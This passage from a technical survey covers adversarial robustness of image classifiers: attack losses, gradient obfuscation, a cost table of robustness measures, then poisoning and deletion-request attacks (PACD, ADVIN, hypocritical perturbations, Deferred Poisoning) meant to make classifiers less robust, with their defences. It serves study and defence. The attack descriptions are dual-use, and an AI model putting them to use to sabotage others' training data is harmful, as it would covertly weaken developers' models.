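where $M(x)$ is the true-class gap, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. In the example, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$ at either scale, and its gradient has length 0.625 at either scale. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier makes a mistake. It needs at least three classes, which is why the example had to gain one.

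The plain logit gap also avoids saturation, but its gradient scales with the logits, so extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. With APGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% for cross-entropy, 49.5% for the logit gap and 48.5% for DLR. The logit gap overestimated one network's robust accuracy by 21 points relative to DLR, but its estimate was never more than five points lower than DLR's. The choice of loss hardly mattered for networks trained for $\ell_2$ robustness.

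Scores can also be too flat for cross-entropy to work well as an attack loss. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked a GAIRAT network with PGD and multiplied its logits by ten inside the attack. Robust accuracy fell from 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack on a network with ordinary adversarial training. Scaling probably helped against GAIRAT because flat probabilities make cross-entropy push the input towards all the wrong classes at once, while sharper ones concentrate the attack on the runner-up class. More PGD steps barely helped against GAIRAT, so even a long attack can overstate robustness if it uses the wrong loss.

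### What blocked gradients do to a measurement

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named a class of defences that hinder attacks by depriving them of useful gradients. The gradients may be missing or wrong, vary randomly, or vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences the paper examined from a leading 2018 conference relied on one of these effects.

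A network can block gradients even when nothing in its design obviously obstructs them. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only this front end, for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. The front end is fully differentiable, barely alters the image, and has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through.

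The experiments tested two versions on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255: a single network with a front end, and an ensemble of three such networks that picks one at random for each query. The classifiers behind the front ends had been adversarially trained against perturbations of only 2/255.

| Attack | Single network | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
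| Gradient attacks and Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The adaptive attack computes perturbations for the classifier alone, without the front end, and then applies them to the complete system. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it exposes much of the single network's weakness. It fails against the ensemble, presumably because it compares scores between queries, and those scores come from different networks.

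A score of 90.8% would put the ensemble 17 points above the top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised classifiers, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one, and the program only gives a warning that is easy to miss. Even 18.2% is only an upper bound on the ensemble's robust accuracy.

The same problem affects every measure that relies on gradient attacks, including boundary distance and boundary thickness. Certificates from randomized smoothing or Lipschitz constants avoid it because they are computed without searching for an adversarial example.

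Boytsov and colleagues found some warning signs of blocked gradients. Gradient-free attacks did better than gradient-based ones, whereas the reverse held for networks with ordinary adversarial training. Some predictions also survived attacks with no limit on the perturbation's size, a sign that the attacks were failing. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five of the usual checks for such signs and still appear robust because its gradients are blocked.

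### The measures side by side

A measure that is fast enough for testing can be too slow for training. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 200 epochs means processing an image ten million times. Ten-step PGD adds about 200 million passes, and a search that takes 2,000 passes per image would add 20 billion. Marro's exact solver takes roughly one core-hour per image even for very small networks, so it would need more than a thousand years on a single core.

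In the table, "passes" counts forward and backward passes for one input, excluding the extra backward pass that a weight update needs. The AutoAttack figure is for an image on which all four attacks fail under Croce and Hein's settings. It includes 1,900 gradient iterations at two passes each, plus 5,000 queries for Square Attack.

| Measure | Bound on boundary distance | Gradient for training | Passes per input | Effect of rescaling the logits |
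|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | None | Yes, except at ties | 1 | Changes in proportion |
| Probability gap | None | Yes, but vanishes for confident predictions | 1 | Changes |
| First-order estimate from the logit gap | None | Needs second derivatives | 2 for one rival | None |
| Minimum-norm attack | Upper | Yes, at the boundary point found | About 30 to many thousands | None, unless the attack stalls |
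| Exact solver | Exact | Yes, at the nearest boundary point | About a core-hour on small networks | None |
| Interval bounds at a fixed size | Lower | Yes, except at kinks | About 2 | None |
| Lipschitz radius | Lower | Yes, except at ties | 1, once the constant is known | None, if the constant is updated |
| Smoothed radius from votes | Lower, for the smoothed classifier, with stated confidence | None from sampled votes | 2,000 to 100,000 | None |
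| Soft smoothed radius | Lower, for the classifier that averages probabilities, after allowing for sampling error | Yes | 16 in MACER's CIFAR-10 training, far more to certify | Changes |
| Boundary thickness | None | None when sampled, unless a smooth function replaces the indicator | About 170 | Changes |
| Adversarial hypervolume | None | Yes, at the attacked inputs | About 400 | Changes |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | None for one input; upper bound on true robust accuracy | None | Up to about 8,800 per perturbation size | None, unless the attacks stall |

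## Attacks designed to make a classifier less robust

Every attack discussed so far changes an input after training. An attacker can also interfere earlier, by altering the training data or by asking the classifier's owner to delete some of it. Ideally, the attacker wants a classifier that still labels ordinary inputs correctly but is much easier to fool. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes these "robustness attacks" from attacks that lower accuracy. They are harder to notice, because a developer who checks only accuracy on test images may see nothing wrong. They also differ from backdoors, which make a classifier err only when a particular trigger appears in the input.

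### Training as the inner problem

The attacker chooses some altered training data $u$, but what matters is the robustness of the classifier that someone else later trains on it. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{u}\; R\big(\theta^*(u)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(u) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, D \cup u).$$

Here $D$ is the rest of the training data, $\mathcal{L}$ is the victim's training loss, and $R$ is a robustness measure computed on unaltered images. The attacker also limits how far each altered image may be from the original, so that the altered image looks normal and its label is still correct.

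Mehra and colleagues solve a one-dimensional case exactly. Suppose two equally large classes lie on a line, with average positions $-1$ and 1. A linear classifier trained with squared error puts its threshold halfway between the averages, at 0. An attacker who can move each of the first class's training points by up to 0.2 does best to move them all away from the second class. The first average becomes $-1.2$, the threshold moves to $-0.1$, and every correctly classified test point of the first class is now 0.1 closer to the boundary. Moving half the points by 0.4 would have the same effect, because the threshold depends only on the averages.

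Deep networks have no such formula, so the attacker has to estimate how a small change in the data would change the trained weights, and then how that change in the weights would change $R$. The second step needs the gradient of $R$ with respect to the weights, so $R$ cannot be robust accuracy or a count of noisy votes.

Most of the other measures take too much computation for an attacker to use. An attacker who revises the data 10,000 times and evaluates $R$ on 20 images each time makes 200,000 evaluations. Certifying that many CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 noisy copies each would take about five weeks at the speed Cohen and colleagues measured. Marro's exact solver would take more than 20 years on a single core. The soft radius from MACER is a natural choice because it has a gradient and takes about 20 forward passes. Even with this measure, Mehra and colleagues left out ImageNet because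 the two-level problem took too much computation.

Fully retraining the network after every revision would also be too slow, so the attacker works with weights that only approximate those the victim will end up with. An attack can therefore do well on its own objective but still fail when the victim trains a new network from scratch.

### Shrinking the certified radius of one class

PACD (Poisoning Against Certified Defenses), an attack by Mehra and colleagues, lowers the average soft radius of one target class by altering only that class's training images. For CIFAR-10, they targeted ships and let each colour value change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. They trained five new networks on the altered data and certified 500 unaltered test images of ships with the standard sampling procedure, which doesn't use the soft radius. The table gives the results at a noise level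 of 0.25.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Poisoned | Accuracy on ships, clean data | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

The average radius fell by 25% to 89% across MNIST and CIFAR-10, three training methods and several noise levels. The paper's summary reports a drop of more than 30%, which holds in 11 of the 15 cases. SmoothAdv on MNIST lost the least, about a quarter.

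The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero, so part of its fall comes from lost accuracy. Dividing each average by the share of ships classified correctly removes that part and gives the average radius of the correctly classified ships. With training on noisy images, this fell from about 0.61 to 0.22, so the classifier also became much less robust on the ships it still classified correctly.

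PACD therefore lowers accuracy. If the other nine classes were unaffected, the worst case in the table would lower overall accuracy by about six percentage points, which a developer might attribute to chance. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal the problem. The certificates remain valid, and a developer who certified some clean images of ships would see how small the radii had become.

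Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers with PGD to test whether poisoning had moved the boundary or only made robustness harder to certify. For networks trained on noisy images at the same noise level, poisoning reduced the average $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example found by PGD from 1.75 to 0.13. The true average distance was therefore at most 0.13 after poisoning, and it was at least 0.52 before, since that was the average certified radius on clean data. Unless the two samples of ships were very different, the true average distance must have fallen, however weak the PGD attack was. On MNIST, the distance found by PGD also fell, from 3.27 to 1.34, but 1.34 is above the clean certified radius of 0.90, so these bounds don't establish whether the true distance fell.

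Ordinary poisoning had much less effect on robustly trained networks. Mehra and colleagues optimised one set of ship images to lower accuracy under standard training, and accuracy on ships fell from 93% to 0.4%. When they trained on the same images with the three robust methods, accuracy on ships fell by at most 4.5 points. This comparison covers only accuracy, so the radii may still have shrunk. They measured radii for a cruder poisoning method that overlays a faint picture from another class, and it lowered the average radius by at most 18%.

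None of the defences tested removed the effect of PACD. Data optimised against one robust training method also reduced the certified radii of networks trained with the other two, and data made with a ResNet-20 worked against networks with 56 and 110 layers. Penalising large weights is a known remedy for ordinary poisoning, but on MNIST, with noisy training and a moderate penalty, PACD still lowered the average certified radius from 1.29 to 0.58. A stronger penalty lowered the radius considerably even on clean data.

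### Undermining adversarial training

An attacker who wants to lower the robust accuracy of a victim that uses adversarial training faces three nested problems: choosing the data, training a network on it, and attacking that network. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues formulate this problem, then replace it with a much simpler one. They train a separate, slightly robust network and alter each training image so that this network classifies it *more* easily. They call these changes hypocritical perturbations because the changes seem helpful.

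A variant of the earlier toy problem shows why this does harm. It has one reliable feature and a hundred weak ones that average 0.3 times the label. In adversarial training, shifts of up to 0.6 can move each weak feature's average from 0.3 to $-0.3$, so the classifier learns to ignore these features. If an attacker adds 0.6 times the label to every feature of the training data, the weak features' average rises to 0.9. The worst shift in training then lowers it to 0.3, so these features seem safe to use. On unaltered test data their average is still 0.3, and a shift of 0.6 makes them point to the wrong class.

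Tao and colleagues prove that, in this kind of problem, adversarial training on the altered data gives the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data. Altering the data in the opposite direction, to make it harder to classify, does not have this effect. In the example, that alteration changes the weak features to $-0.3$, which the shifts used in training can still cancel out.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) takes a more destructive approach, called ADVIN (Adversarially Inducing Noise). It adds features of a second class to every training image, using the same second class for all images of a given class. Every picture of a cat, for example, might acquire faint features of a deer but keep the label "cat". The network learns to treat deer features as evidence of a cat, which is useless on ordinary photographs. Choosing the second class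 at random for each image did not work, because the network then had no consistent false rule to learn.

The table compares the two methods on ResNet-18 networks with standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with changes of up to 8/255.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy, clean data | Poisoned | Robust accuracy, clean data | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
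| CIFAR-10 | ADVIN | 85.1% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 0.6% |
| | Hypocritical | 82.2% | 88.1% | 50.6% | 37.6% |
| SVHN | ADVIN | 91.4% | 63.9% | 56.9% | 0.5% |
| | Hypocritical | 94.0% | 96.1% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ADVIN | 57.5% | 46.7% | 27.2% | 11.5% |
| | Hypocritical | 56.2% | 62.2% | 28.4% | 21.5% |

ADVIN nearly eliminates robustness on two of the datasets, but it lowers accuracy so much that any developer would notice. It can change training images by up to 32/255, four times the limit for the hypocritical perturbations. The hypocritical perturbations do less damage but are much harder to notice because they raise accuracy on unaltered images, so a developer who judged the data by test accuracy would prefer the poisoned version.

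Neither method optimises the robust accuracy of the victim's network, so these results are a fair test of whether the surrogate works. PGD is enough to establish ADVIN's effect on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since robust accuracy is already below 1% and a stronger attack could only lower it. The choice of attack matters more for the hypocritical perturbations, which have a smaller effect. Tao and colleagues also used AutoAttack, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 47.0% to 35.4%, so the loss is not specific to PGD.

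Robust error-minimizing noise (REM) also reduces robustness, but as a side effect. It was designed to make personal photographs useless as training data, and its inventors measured only its effect on accuracy. The appendix to *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* reports that REM lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.1%. An improved version of the hypocritical perturbations lowers it to 32.8%, a difference within the variation between training runs, but takes 36 minutes to compute for CIFAR-10, compared with over 22 hours for REM.

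The best defence is to train against larger perturbations. If the attacker moved an image by at most $\varepsilon$, any test input within $\varepsilon$ of the original is within $2\varepsilon$ of the altered version. Tao and colleagues use this to prove that adversarial training with a limit of $2\varepsilon$ is always sufficient. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 14/255 brought robust accuracy under AutoAttack back to 48.6%, slightly above the figure for clean data with the usual limit. Accuracy on unaltered images was 80.0%. Blurring the training images helped less, giving a robust accuracy of 40.1%.

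Larger training perturbations also weaken ADVIN. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, robust accuracy was 44% on the poisoned data and 53% on clean data. Switching to TRADES or MART without raising the limit left robust accuracy below 2%.

### Raising the curvature of the loss

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack on developers who use ordinary training. The attack alters the training images so that the network still fits them but its loss curves sharply around each one. A small change to the input can then greatly increase the loss. The attack measures curvature by the size of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input.

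Computing the full Hessian matrix for one CIFAR-10 image took about 8 seconds, which is too slow for an objective that the attack evaluates repeatedly. He and colleagues instead compute the product of the Hessian and a single direction, which takes about 0.008 seconds. The length of this product is a lower bound on the size of the matrix. The bound isn't always tight, although they suggest it is. In the shared example, it is zero for any direction parallel to the boundary. But in their experiments the shortcut did nearly as much damage as the full matrix, and they could poison all of CIFAR-10 in about four hours.

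Curvature is a questionable proxy for robustness because it depends on the scale of the logits. In the shared example, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss at $(1, 0)$ has a size of 2.6, but multiplying the logits by ten reduces this to about 0.000005 without moving the boundary. An attack that raises curvature might only be making the network less confident, so showing that it reduces robustness requires a measurement other than curvature.

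He et al. used several measures of robustness. With DeepFool, they measured the perturbation needed to change the classifier's answer, expressed as a percentage of the image's vector length. The training images in these tests had been changed by at most 3/255.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean data | Poisoned | DeepFool distance, clean data | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% | 72% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
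| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 1.24% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 1.19% | 0.32% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% | 88% | 5.39% | 1.10% |

The claim that poisoned networks perform normally holds on Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, where VGG16 lost 14 points of accuracy. The size of the drop in robustness is also uncertain. DeepFool often overestimates distances, perhaps by different amounts on clean and poisoned networks. The distances found by PGD fell much less on Tiny-ImageNet (from 0.50% to 0.42% for ResNet-18). He et al. did not use AutoAttack.

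Random noise tests robustness without depending on the quality of an attack. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise lowered the clean VGG16 network's accuracy from 89% to 80% and the poisoned network's from 75% to 45%, so the poisoned network is more fragile, not just less confident.

Adversarial training on the poisoned images raised the DeepFool distance of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 0.39% to 0.79%, TRADES raised it to 0.85%, and training on noisy images raised it to 0.92%. All three stayed below the 1.24% of an ordinary network trained on clean data. He et al. conclude that the usual defences are not enough, but the paper doesn't report the proper comparison, which is with networks trained on clean data using the same defences. Penalising the curvature directly during training raised the distance to 1.54% but reduced accuracy to 71%.

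### Asking for data to be deleted

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted. For a trained network, complying may mean removing the data's influence on the weights. Retraining without the data does this exactly but takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed approximations that take less, known as machine unlearning. An attacker who has contributed training data can choose which parts to withdraw.

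Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, call their version of this the adversarial unlearning attack. It alters no data. For a chosen test image, it selects training images to delete according to two criteria, both measured in the network's feature space:

- **Local density.** The deletions should leave the test image with few close neighbours, since the network has probably learned a less reliable boundary where data are sparse.
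- **Direction.** The deleted neighbours should lie in the direction in which an adversarial perturbation would push the image.

Neither criterion is a robustness measure, so the attack avoids computing robustness for every possible set of deletions. Finding the best set would still be infeasible, so Zhao and colleagues use approximate searches.

The experiments used adversarially trained networks and "hard" images, which the network classified correctly under attack before any deletions. After deleting 100 training images (0.2% of the training set) for each hard image, PGD with changes of up to 8/255 succeeded on about 88% of the hard images on CIFAR-10. Deleting random images, or those closest to the hard image in pixel space, had a much smaller effect.

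Each set of deletions targets one chosen image, and the success rate for hard images starts at zero by definition, so the result does not mean that robust accuracy fell by 88 points. Zhao and colleagues also ran PGD for only seven steps, so a better attack might have found adversarial examples for some of the hard images before the deletions. A successful attack after the deletions therefore doesn't prove that they made the image vulnerable.

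Part of the damage could come from the approximate way the network removes deleted data. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried SISA, which splits the training data among several networks and retrains the affected ones. With 50 deletions, Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded on about 66% of hard images, so approximation can't be the whole explanation. But retraining alone might make some borderline images vulnerable, and the conference paper doesn't compare its SISA test with random deletions. Zhao and colleagues leave detection and defence to future work.

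*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that choosing the most harmful deletion requests is a form of the knapsack problem, which is intractable in the worst case. Requests based on the Shapley value, an estimate of how much each example contributes to a model's performance, still do more harm than random ones. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes deletion requests that change how certain a model is without changing its predicted labels. These requests could mislead an operator who uses the output gap to find fragile inputs.

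### How much data the attacker needs

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker controls much of the training data. ADVIN, the hypocritical perturbations and Deferred Poisoning alter the whole training set in their main experiments, and PACD alters a whole class, a tenth of the data. By comparison, *SAGE* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of some web-scale image collections by buying expired domains. Full control is more plausible for an organisation that publishes its own dataset and doesn't want competitors to build robust models from it, the case Tao and colleagues consider.

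Attacks on adversarial training lose most of their effect when the attacker can alter only part of the training set. When ADVIN had altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under PGD was 37.9%, slightly higher than the 35.2% from training on only the clean 20%. For the hypocritical perturbations, the figures were 43.7% and 38.0%. In both cases, keeping the poisoned images produced a more robust classifier than discarding them, though a less robust one than training on a fully clean dataset.

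Deferred Poisoning did little harm when it altered 20% of the data. When it altered 40%, the VGG16 network's DeepFool distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.19% to 0.73%, while accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%. The full attack is much easier to notice because it lowered accuracy by 14 points. PACD needs less data to attack only a few inputs. Altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images for each of five chosen test images of birds reduced the average certified radius of those test images from 0.63 to 0.26.

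Attacks that use deletion requests have a different limit, because an attacker can withdraw only data that they or their accomplices supplied. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out that in a large system these requests would arrive mixed with ordinary ones, and hypothesizes that the ordinary deletions might sometimes weaken the attack. It also notes that deletions can make a model worse even after perfect retraining, because less data remains.

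A developer could in principle certify the training process by proving that no permitted change to the data would alter the result by more than a stated amount. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes such bounds for both poisoning and unlearning. The bounds are sound but, like interval bounds for a single input, may be too loose to be useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes the looseness by encoding all of training as a mixed-integer program. Exact solvers are already slow for a single image on a small trained network, so exact certificates of training are unlikely to reach networks of ordinary size soon.
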